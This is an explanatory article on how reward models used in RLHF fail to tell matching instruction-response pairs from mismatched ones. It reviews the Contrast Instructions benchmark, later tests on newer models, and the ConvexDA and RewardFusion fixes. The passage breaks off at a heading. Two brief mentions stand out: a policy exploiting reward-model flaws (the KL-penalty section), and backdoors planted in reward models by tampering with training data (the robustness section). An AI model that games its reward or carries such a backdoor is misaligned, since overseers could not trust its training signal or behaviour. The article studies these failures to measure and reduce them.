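# Reward model inconsistency under similar prompts and its effect on RLHF

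## What is reward inconsistency, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. It uses a second model, the reward model, which takes an instruction and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. The instruction is the whole prompt, including any text to translate, summarise or paraphrase. The language model being trained, called the policy, learns to write responses that get high scores. People judge responses only while the reward model is being trained. After that, the reward model's scores replace their judgments, so its mistakes can pass into the policy.

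Reward inconsistency is a reward model's failure to score matching instruction-response pairs above mismatched ones. Suppose a user asks what RAM stands for and gets "Read-Only Memory", a short, fluent answer that would be right for ROM. A reward model that scores it above "Random Access Memory" has missed the difference between two very similar prompts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this failure in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* and proposed a benchmark for it, Contrast Instructions. In the older sense used in language-processing research, a "consistent" model is usually one whose output stays the same when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. Shen and colleagues use the word for a reward model whose scores change when the meaning does.

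### From preferences to a trained policy

RLHF normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model trains further on example instructions paired with good responses. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy and, later, the reference used to keep the policy from drifting too far.

The reward model comes next. Annotators compare two responses to one instruction and mark the better one. Write $I$ for the instruction, $r^+$ for the preferred response, $r^-$ for the other, and $R_\theta(I \circ r)$ for the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the instruction and response joined into one text. Training minimises the ranking loss:

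$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,\,r^+,\,r^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(I \circ r^+) - R_\theta(I \circ r^-)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the preference data, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss on a comparison is about 0.69 when both responses get the same score, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points. Training therefore widens the lead of preferred responses. The formula uses only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same instruction, so adding the same amount (a prompt offset) to the scores of all responses to one instruction doesn't change the loss, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*.

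In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small, bounded steps. With $\phi$ for the policy's parameters, the quantity to maximise is:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R_\theta(I \circ r) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(r \mid I)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(r \mid I)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(r)\big]$$

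Here $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(r \mid I)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $r$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(r \mid I)$ is the probability under the supervised model. The $\beta$ term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalizes the policy for responses that are unlikely under the supervised model, which limits how far the policy can exploit flaws in the reward model. The optional $\gamma$ term keeps pretraining text ($D_{\mathrm{pre}}$) probable. Shen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0 and started $\beta$ at 0.2. Human preferences enter this objective only through $R_\theta$.

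### Two instructions, two responses

Each item in Contrast Instructions contains two similar instructions, $I^A$ and $I^B$, and the response that people preferred for each, $r^A$ and $r^B$. Pairing each instruction with each response gives four pairs, two matched and two mismatched.

Response consistency ($C_{\mathrm{res}}$) holds the instruction fixed and swaps the response. It is the share of items in the benchmark $D$ for which the matching response scores higher:

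$$C_{\mathrm{res}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \mathbf{1}\big[R_\theta(I^A \circ r^A) > R_\theta(I^A \circ r^B)\big]$$

Instruction consistency ($C_{\mathrm{ins}}$) holds the response fixed and swaps the instruction:

$$C_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \mathbf{1}\big[R_\theta(I^A \circ r^A) > R_\theta(I^B \circ r^A)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the inequality in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The RAM and ROM questions show how the two measures can give different results. The four scores below are invented for illustration.

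| Illustrative scores | $r^A$: "Random Access Memory." | $r^B$: "Read-Only Memory." |
|---|---|---|
| $I^A$: "What does RAM stand for in computing?" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $I^B$: "What does ROM stand for in computing?" | 0.9 | 1.1 |

$C_{\mathrm{res}}$ compares the scores in the top row. The right answer to the RAM question gets 0.6 and the wrong one gets 0.4, so the item passes. $C_{\mathrm{ins}}$ compares the scores in the left column. "Random Access Memory" gets 0.6 under the RAM question, which it answers, and 0.9 under the ROM question, which it doesn't, so the item fails. Yet this hypothetical reward model ranks the responses correctly under both questions. The item fails only because the model adds 0.5 to the score of every response to the ROM question. Without that offset, the item would pass on both measures.

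A result near 50 on either measure means that the reward model's scores carry little information about whether a response fits its instruction, but it doesn't show that the scores are noise. A coin toss would get 50, and so would a reward model that judged writing quality well but ignored fit. Suppose each score were the sum of one number for the instruction and another for the response. The model would then put $r^A$ above $r^B$ under every instruction or under none, and because the labels A and B are arbitrary, it would be right about half the time. The same applies to comparisons between instructions.

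### Where the pairs come from

Shen and colleagues used four public datasets of human-ranked responses: StackExchange for question answering, WMT for machine translation, Twitter for paraphrasing tweets and RealSumm for summarising news. They split each dataset into training, development and test sets, and built the benchmark from the test sets, which the reward models had not seen.

To find similar instructions they used SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model by Tianyu Gao, Xingcheng Yao and Danqi Chen. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that related texts end up close together. SimCSE learns to do so by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes the others apart. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as a similarity score, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. Shen and colleagues kept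 pairs of instructions with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The lower limit keeps the pairs alike enough to be hard to tell apart. The upper limit removes near-paraphrases, which would deserve the same response. (Their appendix mentions 0.8 to 0.9 as an example of the range, so the lower limit may not have been the same throughout.)

This procedure needs no annotators and works on any preference dataset, which is its main attraction. It also means that the pairs are retrieved ones. Nobody took a prompt and changed a single word in it to make its partner, and the two halves of an item can differ in many ways at once. The published examples vary a good deal:

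- The StackExchange pair asks for the primary colours in subtractive and in additive colour models. It is close to the ideal case, because one word decides the answer and the swapped response is plainly wrong.
- The WMT pair consists of two German sentences about the same Indonesian earthquake, one of which mentions a tsunami and the other the province of Central Sulawesi.
- The Twitter pair consists of two tweets about the quarterback EJ Manuel being the first of his position to go in the 2013 draft. The "wrong" paraphrase would pass as a loose version of either tweet.
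- The RealSumm pair sets an article about a woman who lost her home on Staten Island in the storms of October 2012 beside one about a couple in Devon who had almost given up hope of having a child.

The last of these is not a minimal change of prompt. The two stories share little beyond a theme of lost hope, and a summary of one names people who are not in the other. The task prompt, which every RealSumm instruction contains, may have raised the similarity score, but Shen and colleagues do not say whether they embedded it along with the article. They describe the pairs as "lexically similar", but the wording of the RealSumm pair is not very similar, and an embedding model responds to topic and meaning as well as wording.

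A failure can mean different things on different items. On the colour question, it suggests that the reward model missed a word. On the news stories, it would have to mean that the model barely connects a summary with its article, which is a more basic fault. Contrast Instructions cannot distinguish these faults, though a benchmark of edited prompts could.

### The baseline results

For the main test, Shen and colleagues used the ranking loss to train reward models from LLaMA-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. They trained one model per dataset (single-task) and one on the mixture of all four (multi-task), using low-rank adaptation, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only small matrices added to a frozen model. For StackExchange, the single-task scores come from a public reward model, the official StackLLaMA checkpoint.

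Averaged over the four datasets, the single-task reward models scored 53.6 on response consistency and 49.4 on instruction consistency. The multi-task model scored 53.0 and 48.8, and human judges scored 82.8 and 81.7. The single-task results for each dataset are below, next to the same models' accuracy on ordinary held-out preference pairs, where both responses answer the same instruction.

| Dataset | Ordinary test accuracy | $C_{\mathrm{res}}$ | $C_{\mathrm{ins}}$ | Human $C_{\mathrm{res}}$ | Human $C_{\mathrm{ins}}$ |
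|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 67.3 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| WMT | 78.0 | 56.4 | 48.4 | 89.0 | 84.3 |
| Twitter | 85.0 | 60.1 | 48.5 | 83.0 | 81.2 |
| RealSumm | 72.1 | 47.7 | 52.6 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Average | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The first column shows that these reward models had learned something from their training data, since they agreed with human preferences on about three in four ordinary pairs. An engineer who looked only at that number would have had no warning of the scores in the other columns.

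Shen and colleagues expected response consistency to be higher than instruction consistency because, like the ranking loss, it compares two responses to one instruction. It was higher on average, but nearly all of the advantage comes from WMT and Twitter, and on RealSumm the order is reversed. If the published example is typical, RealSumm's mismatched pairs should be the easiest to spot, yet the reward model ranked the right summary first in fewer than half of them.

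Smaller base models gave much the same picture. The table shows their averages over the four datasets, again with the ranking loss alone.

| Base model | Ordinary test accuracy | $C_{\mathrm{res}}$ | $C_{\mathrm{ins}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 74.1 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 73.5 | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| GPT2-1.5B | 72.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

Ordinary accuracy rises steadily with model size, by about three points from the smallest model to the largest. Consistency shows no such trend, and the largest of the four models has the lowest instruction consistency. Within this range, extra parameters improved the reward model on its training task but did very little to improve how well it accounts for the prompt. The range is narrow by present standards, stopping at seven billion parameters.

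### Are the items themselves sound?

Because the items were constructed automatically, many of them could lack a clear right answer, in which case scores near 50 would reflect problems with the benchmark rather than with the reward models. The human scores in the table above only partly rule this out, since people without search engines or other tools missed almost one item in five.

When Shen and colleagues let annotators use search engines and tools such as Google Translate, human scores rose to 96.3 on response consistency and 96.1 on instruction consistency. GPT-4 scored 95.5 and 96.0 on the same items. With that much agreement, few of the labels can be wrong, so labeling errors do not explain the reward models' low scores.

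GPT-4's result is a less useful benchmark for reward models because GPT-4 did a different task. Its prompt presented two instruction-response pairs together and asked which one people would prefer, based on relevance, coherence and helpfulness. A reward model scores each pair alone and isn't told to consider relevance. GPT-4 was also far larger than any of the reward models here. Its score of 96 shows that the text contains the information needed to match instruction and response, but not that a reward model of LLaMA-7B's size could reach the same level with better training.

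The human baseline is limited because it comes from only three judges, all of them authors of the paper, who took a majority vote on 100 randomly selected items. It is unclear whether that means 100 per dataset. The human scores for response consistency are all whole numbers, as counts out of 100 would be, but those for instruction consistency (such as 82.1 and 84.3) are not. The judges also built the benchmark and know what its items test, which may raise their scores a little. Even so, the gap between the human and reward model scores is around thirty points, while the margin of error on a score near 82 is about eight points with a sample of 100.

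Shen and colleagues report neither the number of items in each benchmark nor error bars on the reward models' consistency scores. In the preprint of the same title, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), the caption to the table of examples mentions "statistics", but the table contains none. The preprint links to a public repository for the datasets and code, where the items could in principle be counted. Without those counts, small differences in the scores are hard to interpret. On a benchmark of 100 items, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time, and it would take about 740 items before the average response consistency score of 53.6 fell outside the corresponding range. That average may therefore be slightly better than chance or no better than chance. The differences between base models, most of them under two points, are probably not worth interpreting. The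 reward models were far below human performance, and that finding holds for any plausible benchmark size.

The finding is also about reward models from 2023. There seem to be no published Contrast Instructions scores for any reward model from 2025 or 2026, and the nearest recent tests measure somewhat different things. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used language models to write four responses to the same task in different styles, and then a prompt tailored to each. Its pairwise test, like response consistency, compares two responses to one prompt, but the responses differ in style rather than content. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly 69.97% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came closer to instruction consistency by scoring each response under its own prompt and under four other random prompts. For six reward models of seven to eight billion parameters,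 the true prompt beat all four in 88% to 99% of cases, against 20% for guessing. A random prompt is usually about something else entirely, so this mismatch is much easier to detect than one between RAM and ROM, and the high scores don't show how the same models would do on similar prompts.

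## Why do reward models miss a changed prompt, and do newer ones still miss it?

Two features of ordinary reward model training could produce the near-chance scores on Contrast Instructions. The ranking loss never compares scores across instructions, which affects instruction consistency. Preference data also rarely include a response to a different question, which affects both measures. Later studies test these explanations on newer models, though mostly with mismatches that are easier to spot than one between RAM and ROM.

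### The loss leaves prompt offsets open

Let $c(I)$ be any prompt offset, and suppose a second reward model gives the scores $R'_\theta(I \circ r) = R_\theta(I \circ r) + c(I)$. The offset cancels in the ranking loss, so the two models have the same loss on any preference dataset, the same ordinary test accuracy and the same response consistency. Their instruction consistency can differ, because an item now passes only if

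$$R_\theta(I^A \circ r^A) - R_\theta(I^B \circ r^A) > c(I^B) - c(I^A).$$

Nothing in the loss determines the right-hand side. The invented scores below, for the two questions about primary colours, show the effect.

| Illustrative scores | "Cyan, magenta, yellow" | "Red, green, blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive question | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Additive question | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Additive question with an offset of 2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

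Without the offset, each answer scores higher under its own question, so the item passes whichever question counts as $I^A$. With the offset, "cyan, magenta, yellow" gets 1.0 under its own question and 2.2 under the other, so the item fails if the subtractive question is $I^A$. It still passes if the additive question is $I^A$, because "red, green, blue" gets 2.9 under its own question and 0.1 under the other. The choice of which question to label $I^A$ is arbitrary, so a reward model with large offsets would score about 50 on instruction consistency even if it ranked the responses perfectly under every question.

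Adding the scores of the two matched pairs and subtracting the scores of the two mismatched ones removes the offsets from the comparison, because each offset is added once and subtracted once. In the example, the result is 1.6 with or without the offset. This check needs only one more score per item than the benchmark already uses, but Shen and colleagues do not report it, so nobody can tell how much of their 49.4 on instruction consistency comes from offsets.

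Offsets in real reward models are not negligible. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses under prompts from other conversations and found that swapping one wrong prompt for another changed a response's score about as much as swapping the response did. Whether the prompt was the response's own had a much larger effect, but the wrong prompts were mostly unrelated to the response. That effect should be smaller when the two prompts are similar, so an offset could more easily outweigh it.

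A loss that penalises wrong offsets doesn't necessarily make a reward model more sensitive to a changed prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on the same preference pairs with different losses, then measured how far scores fell under random wrong prompts. Scores fell by about 2.0 standard deviations with the ranking loss, and by about 2.8 when the model was trained to predict people's graded ratings, which penalises wrong offsets. Training it to predict 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other also sets the average score for each prompt, but scores then fell by 1.95, no better than with the ranking loss. The graded ratings therefore seem to have helped for some reason beyond setting the offset.

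Subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses, which seems like an easier fix, can do harm when the scores are used to filter a whole dataset. The subtraction doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank, but it does change which responses are kept across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it on 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each. For each prompt, they subtracted the average score of twelve further responses written by two small language models. They then compared the top-scoring 30% of responses before and after the subtraction, using six reward models. Before it, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale of 0 to 4, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The subtraction lowered those averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the reward model with the largest drop, this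 removed about three quarters of the improvement over a random choice.

The prompt-level part of a score thus carries information about which prompts received good responses, although the ranking loss does not train for it. But much of it does not reflect human ratings. On HelpSteer2, where average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. Prompt offsets explain only part of this, since much of the clustering by prompt remained when one fixed instruction replaced every prompt. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, which alone can give them similar scores.

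### A scorer that depends only on the response

Ignoring the instruction would explain low response consistency, because a reward model that did this would score the same response higher under both of an item's instructions and be right about half the time. Offsets cannot explain it, because response consistency compares two responses under the same instruction.

Training on preference data rarely penalizes a reward model for ignoring the question. Both responses in a training pair attempt the same question, and the preferred one is often clearer, more detailed or better written, which the model can detect from the response alone. Contrast Instructions removes this cue, because both responses in an item are ones that people preferred.

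The results of Shen and colleagues fit this account, since their standard reward models did far better on ordinary pairs than on response consistency. If a model chose correctly whenever it detected the mismatch and guessed otherwise, their average response consistency of 53.6 would mean that it detected the mismatch in about 7% of items. For Twitter, the best dataset, the figure is about 20%. Contrast fine-tuning, which adds mismatched pairs to the training data, raised both consistency scores, as this account predicts, although the added examples had the same format as the test.

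This doesn't prove that the models ignored the instruction, since they might have used it and still failed to separate two instructions with nearly the same content. Shen and colleagues report no test with the instruction deleted, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. They put more weight on difficulty, arguing that ordinary test sets inflate accuracy because they contain many easy pairs in which one response is clearly bad. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain a failure on the colour questions, where the wrong answer is obviously wrong to anyone who knows the subject.

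Shen and colleagues also compared reward scores with graded human ratings on Twitter and RealSumm, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With their two proposed fixes, ConvexDA and RewardFusion, the correlation was 0.597 on one dataset and 0.423 on the other, compared with 0.456 and 0.361 for the standard reward models. The standard models' scores varied most among responses that people rated about equally.

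These correlations are weak evidence of inconsistency specifically. Each seems to pool responses to many instructions, so score offsets between instructions would lower it even if the model ranked the responses to each instruction well. Moderate values are also normal for newer reward models. On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found pooled correlations of 0.30–0.50 for six models. The range rose to 0.41–0.59 when they measured each score and rating relative to the other response to the same prompt.

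### Maths reward models with the question removed or swapped

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the missing test on four newer reward models that judge solutions to maths problems. Three were process reward models, which score a solution step by step, and the fourth was an outcome reward model, which scores the solution as a whole. These models learn from labels of correct and incorrect work instead of the ranking loss. The labels fix the level of the scores as well as their order, so the offset argument does not apply, but the experiment is relevant to the second explanation.

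For each problem, a language model wrote $N$ solutions and the reward model picked the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N. Xu and colleagues repeated the selection after deleting the question from the reward model's input, and again after replacing it with the question from another problem. The table shows the percentage of selected solutions with a correct final answer, averaged over four sets of problems.

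| Reward model | $N$ | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The Skywork models lost at most 0.4 points when the question was removed. The Llama models lost 3.0 and 1.9 points but kept over two thirds of the gain from selection. So these models achieved most of their gain from the solution alone. This makes sense because a worked solution usually restates the quantities in the problem, and many mistakes are visible without the question.

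Swapping the question removed all or nearly all of the gain for three of the four models. The smallest Skywork model kept about half of its gain, and cutting off the second half of each solution hurt it more than the swap did. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. But if the scores depended only on the response, swapping the question would not change which solution the models picked. The models can work without a question, but a wrong one makes their choices worse.

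Another of their tests is closer to Contrast Instructions. They replaced the numbers in a question with random ones, left the rest unchanged, and measured how much the smaller Skywork model's scores changed. The scores changed more than when the question was deleted or swapped, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The new numbers clearly affected the scores, but Xu and colleagues measured only the size of each change, not its direction, so the solution's score may not always have fallen.

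In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired solutions with unrelated questions and found that the direction of the score change depends on the model. They tested the 7B Skywork model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, another process reward model. Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may also explain its poor best-of-N result with swapped questions, since candidates are hard to rank when all their scores are close to zero. Qwen's scores mostly stayed high.

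Skywork's model learned to estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, while Qwen's learned to find the first wrong step, and a sound solution to a different problem may contain no step that is wrong in itself. This is a plausible reason for the difference, though Tiwari and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, some reward models miss a changed question because their training never required them to check solutions against the question. Preference data may cause the same fault in a chat reward model.

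### Chat reward models in 2026

Reward models for general chat are closer to the ones Shen and colleagues tested, and the newer ones do much better, at least when the wrong prompt is very different from the right one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that random wrong prompts lowered scores by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations in six models of seven to eight billion parameters. Size does not seem to be the reason, because the scores of a Skywork reward model with only 0.6 billion parameters fell by 2.77 standard deviations, and it gave the true prompt the top score 99% of the time.

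The score gap between the true prompt and a replacement shrinks as the two become more similar. Scores fell by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations when the replacement was a related prompt, written by another language model, that asked for something else. They fell by 0.70 to 1.29 when it was a sub-question of the original prompt, and the true prompt scored higher only 69% to 79% of the time. The sub-question test seems to use one alternative per prompt, in which case guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because it changes the prompt and keeps the response fixed, this test is the closest thing to an instruction consistency score for current reward models.

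The figures of 21% to 31% are not error rates, because a response that answers a whole question usually answers part of it too and may reasonably score high under the sub-question. When the alternative was a broader question that included the original one, the response scored higher under the true prompt 90% to 95% of the time. Neither alternative resembles the change from RAM to ROM, which barely alters the wording but makes the old answer false.

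Prompt offsets also affect these comparisons. To measure them, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with one stock reply and scored it under each original prompt and three related ones. By chance, the original prompt should give the highest score 25% of the time. It did so roughly that often for five of the seven models, but 43% and 47% of the time for the other two. Those two models tended to score any reply higher under the original prompt, so part of their apparent sensitivity to a mismatch came from an offset.

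Another result counts against the idea that these models score only the response. With the true prompt, a response that people rated one standard deviation more helpful scored 0.38 to 0.60 standard deviations higher, after controlling for the rating of the other response to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then paired the responses with the four wrong prompts that had the most similar vocabulary. The figure dropped to 0.20 or less for five of the six models, but it would not have changed if they scored only the response. For Tulu-3, it fell only from 0.40 to 0.29. Tulu-3 also had the smallest penalty for random wrong prompts, so it comes closest to scoring the response alone. It is one of the three models in the group trained on pairwise preferences, but the other two reacted strongly to wrong prompts, which suggests that the ranking loss makes this fault possible but not inevitable.

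Input formatting affects how strongly a reward model penalizes a random prompt. Removing the marker that ends the input text cut the random-prompt penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use the marker. An engineer who gave a reward model badly formatted text could therefore wrongly conclude that it ignores prompts.

### When only the wording changes

The opposite failure is a score that changes when a prompt or response is reworded but keeps its meaning. Contrast Instructions doesn't test for this, and a model can have either fault without the other. Ordinary rewording seems to have little effect on current reward models' scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under three paraphrases of its prompt, and differences between paraphrases accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores. Very long prompts are underrepresented in that result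 because 50 of the 519 prompts, which tended to be long, had no valid paraphrase. Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions instead of the questions, and most scores changed by less than 0.1.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would give stable scores when the prompt was reworded, so this stability is ambiguous on its own. The maths models show why both tests are necessary. Skywork's and Qwen's scores were about equally stable under rewording, and only the swapped questions revealed that Qwen's were also stable when the problem changed.

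Rewording chosen to mislead a reward model is a harder test. Shen and colleagues found that small adversarial edits, meant to preserve a response's meaning, steadily lowered the accuracy of every reward model they tested, though larger models were somewhat more robust. They also found that attackers could plant backdoors in reward models by tampering with training data, but doubted that this attack is practical because most institutions select and guard their data carefully.

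## How do ConvexDA and RewardFusion work, and how much do they help?

Shen and colleagues proposed two ways to make a reward model more consistent. ConvexDA changes the training data, and RewardFusion changes how the trained model scores a response. Neither method uses examples in the Contrast Instructions format, because a benchmark is a poor measure of a model trained on its format. Together, the two methods closed about 13% to 15% of the gap between the standard reward model and human judges.

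### ConvexDA

ConvexDA is a form of data augmentation, which means training a model on altered copies of its examples. It starts from one preference example with an instruction, a preferred response and a rejected one.

1. A software tool replaces words in the two responses with synonyms from WordNet or PPDB, two databases of related words and phrases. It produces five versions and leaves the instruction alone.
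2. SimCSE turns each response into a vector of 768 numbers.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each vector to two numbers, which keep the directions in which the versions differ most.
4. The method draws the convex hull of the resulting points, the shape that a rubber band would make if stretched around them, and picks a version that sits at a corner (a vertex).
5. That version replaces the original example, and training continues with the usual ranking loss.

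Suppose the five versions are at (0,0), (4,0), (4,3), (0,3) and (2,1). The first four are the corners of a rectangle and the fifth lies inside it, so only the fifth is excluded. Any of the other four could become the training example, and Shen and colleagues give no rule for choosing among them. Unless the points lie on one line, a hull in two dimensions has at least three corners, so this step can exclude at most two of the five versions. Without PCA it would normally exclude none, because so few points cannot enclose one another in 768 dimensions.

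Shen and colleagues favour corner points as the most critical of the augmented versions. But a corner version is also an outlier, so its meaning may have moved furthest from the original. A synonym tool could turn "red, green, and blue" into "crimson, green, and blue", which no longer correctly answers the question about additive colours but would still be labelled as the preferred response.

### RewardFusion

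RewardFusion leaves training alone. When a new instruction and response arrive, SimCSE searches the training data for examples whose joined text has a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the new pair. The final score is an average over the new pair and these neighbours, weighted by similarity:

$$R_{\mathrm{fusion}}(X) = \sum_{x \in X} \frac{\mathrm{sim}(x,\, I \circ r)}{\sum_{x' \in X} \mathrm{sim}(x',\, I \circ r)}\, R_\theta(x)$$

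Here $X$ contains the new pair $I \circ r$ and its neighbours. Suppose the new pair scores 0.2 and has two neighbours that score 0.8 and 0.5, with similarities of 0.97 and 0.96. The new pair's similarity to itself is 1, so the result is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.2 + 0.97 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.97 + 0.96} \approx 0.50.$$

If the search finds no neighbour, the score stays at 0.2. All the weights lie between 0.95 and 1, so the result is close to a plain average. With ten neighbours, the new pair's own score would get less than a tenth of the total weight.

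The reward model itself scores the neighbours, so the method adds no new human judgments. It could still help, because a model's scores are probably more reliable on its training examples than on new text. Shen and colleagues took the idea from Jake Zhao and Kyunghyun Cho, who used retrieval to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples.

### The gains on the benchmark

The table gives averages over the four datasets for LLaMA-7B. The fifth row, contrast fine-tuning, is a separate method that trains on the benchmark's own format.

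| Method | Ordinary test accuracy | $C_{\mathrm{res}}$ | $C_{\mathrm{ins}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RM | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| ConvexDA | 76.1 | 56.5 | 53.7 |
| RewardFusion | 75.9 | 55.6 | 53.2 |
| ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 76.2 | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| Contrast fine-tuning | 76.6 | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| Human judges | – | 82.8 | 81.7 |

Combining ConvexDA and RewardFusion raised both measures on all four datasets. The gains from the two methods overlap considerably, although Shen and colleagues describe them as complementary. ConvexDA alone added 4.3 points to instruction consistency and RewardFusion alone added 3.8, but the two together added only 4.7. On Twitter, RewardFusion scored higher on instruction consistency alone (53.6) than with ConvexDA added (52.5).

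ConvexDA's score for response consistency is uncertain. It is 56.5 in the main ablation and the full results, but 55.6 in the comparison of base models, where its scores on the four datasets are identical to RewardFusion's. The higher figure is probably right, because a separate experiment on WMT agrees with it. If the lower one were right, the two methods would tie on this measure.

Smaller base models gained less. Using ConvexDA and RewardFusion together raised response consistency by 1.4 to 2.2 points and instruction consistency by 1.7 to 2.1 points on GPT-J-6B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT2-1.5B. Consistency improved on every dataset, which is reassuring since there are no error bars. The numbers still warrant some caution, because GPT-J and GPT-Neo have identical instruction consistency scores on StackExchange under all four conditions (neither method, each alone, and both), which would be a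 strange coincidence for two different models.

RewardFusion depends heavily on its similarity threshold. Shen and colleagues varied it in an experiment whose scores match those for WMT:

| Threshold | Ordinary test accuracy | Contrast Instructions score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| 0.80 | 75.6 | 54.1 |
| 0.85 | 76.8 | 56.2 |
| 0.90 | 77.8 | 57.6 |
| 0.95 | 78.1 | 58.4 |
| 1.00 | 78.0 | 56.4 |

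At a similarity threshold of 1.00, RewardFusion finds no neighbours, so its scores are the same as the standard reward model's. At 0.85 and below, it did worse than the standard reward model on both tests, probably because a looser threshold includes examples that look similar but deserve a different score.

### Does ConvexDA really cost nothing extra?

Shen and colleagues say that ConvexDA does not increase the total computation needed for training, but their timings on WMT contradict this. In the table below, ordinary augmentation keeps every altered version as an extra example.

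| Training data | Relative training time | Ordinary test accuracy | $C_{\mathrm{res}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1.00 | 78.0 | 56.4 |
| Ordinary augmentation, 3 versions | 1.78 | 78.6 | 58.5 |
| ConvexDA, 3 versions | 1.54 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Ordinary augmentation, 5 versions | 1.89 | 79.1 | 60.0 |
| ConvexDA, 5 versions | 1.80 | 79.0 | 59.9 |

With the five versions that Shen and colleagues recommend, ConvexDA took 80% longer than training without augmentation and only about 5% less time than training on all the versions. ConvexDA does not increase the number of training examples, so the extra time may go into producing and embedding the synonyms. The timings are hard to interpret, though, because keeping all five extra versions gives six times as many examples, yet training took less than twice as long. Shen and colleagues stopped training when performance on the development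 set peaked, so the larger dataset may have needed fewer passes.

In the same table, ConvexDA and ordinary augmentation differ by 0.1 points in response consistency, so the gain seems to come from the synonyms, and the convex hull only reduces their number. Picking one of the five versions at random might work as well, but Shen and colleagues did not include that control.

RewardFusion adds no time to reward model training, but during RLHF it requires an embedding and a search of the training data for every response the policy generates. Engineers could reduce this extra work by computing the neighbours' scores in advance.

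### Why smoothing helps only a little

Both fixes smooth the reward model's scores over similar texts. ConvexDA trains the model to keep its ranking when words in a response are replaced with synonyms, and RewardFusion averages a response's score with those of near neighbours. Neither makes scores more sensitive to changes in the prompt, which is what Contrast Instructions tests. ConvexDA never changes a prompt or pairs it with the answer to a different prompt, so its training data still don't penalise a reward model for scoring responses without regard to the prompt.

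A scorer that ignored the instruction would stay at about 50 on both measures, so the gains need an explanation. Smoothing may reduce noise. Suppose a reward model scores the matching response slightly higher on average, but irrelevant details of wording usually shift the scores by more than that. If the differences due to wording follow a normal distribution, halving them would raise response consistency from 53.6 to about 57.2 with no change in the model's sensitivity to the prompt. The two fixes together produce almost exactly this gain. Their individual gains also overlap, as we would expect if both methods remove the same noise.

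This calculation uses a simple model and is not evidence of what happened inside LLaMA-7B, but it does suggest why more smoothing would add little. To reach the human score of 82.8, smoothing would have to cut the noise to about a tenth of its original size, and the threshold experiment shows that heavier averaging soon removes useful differences as well.

### Contrast fine-tuning

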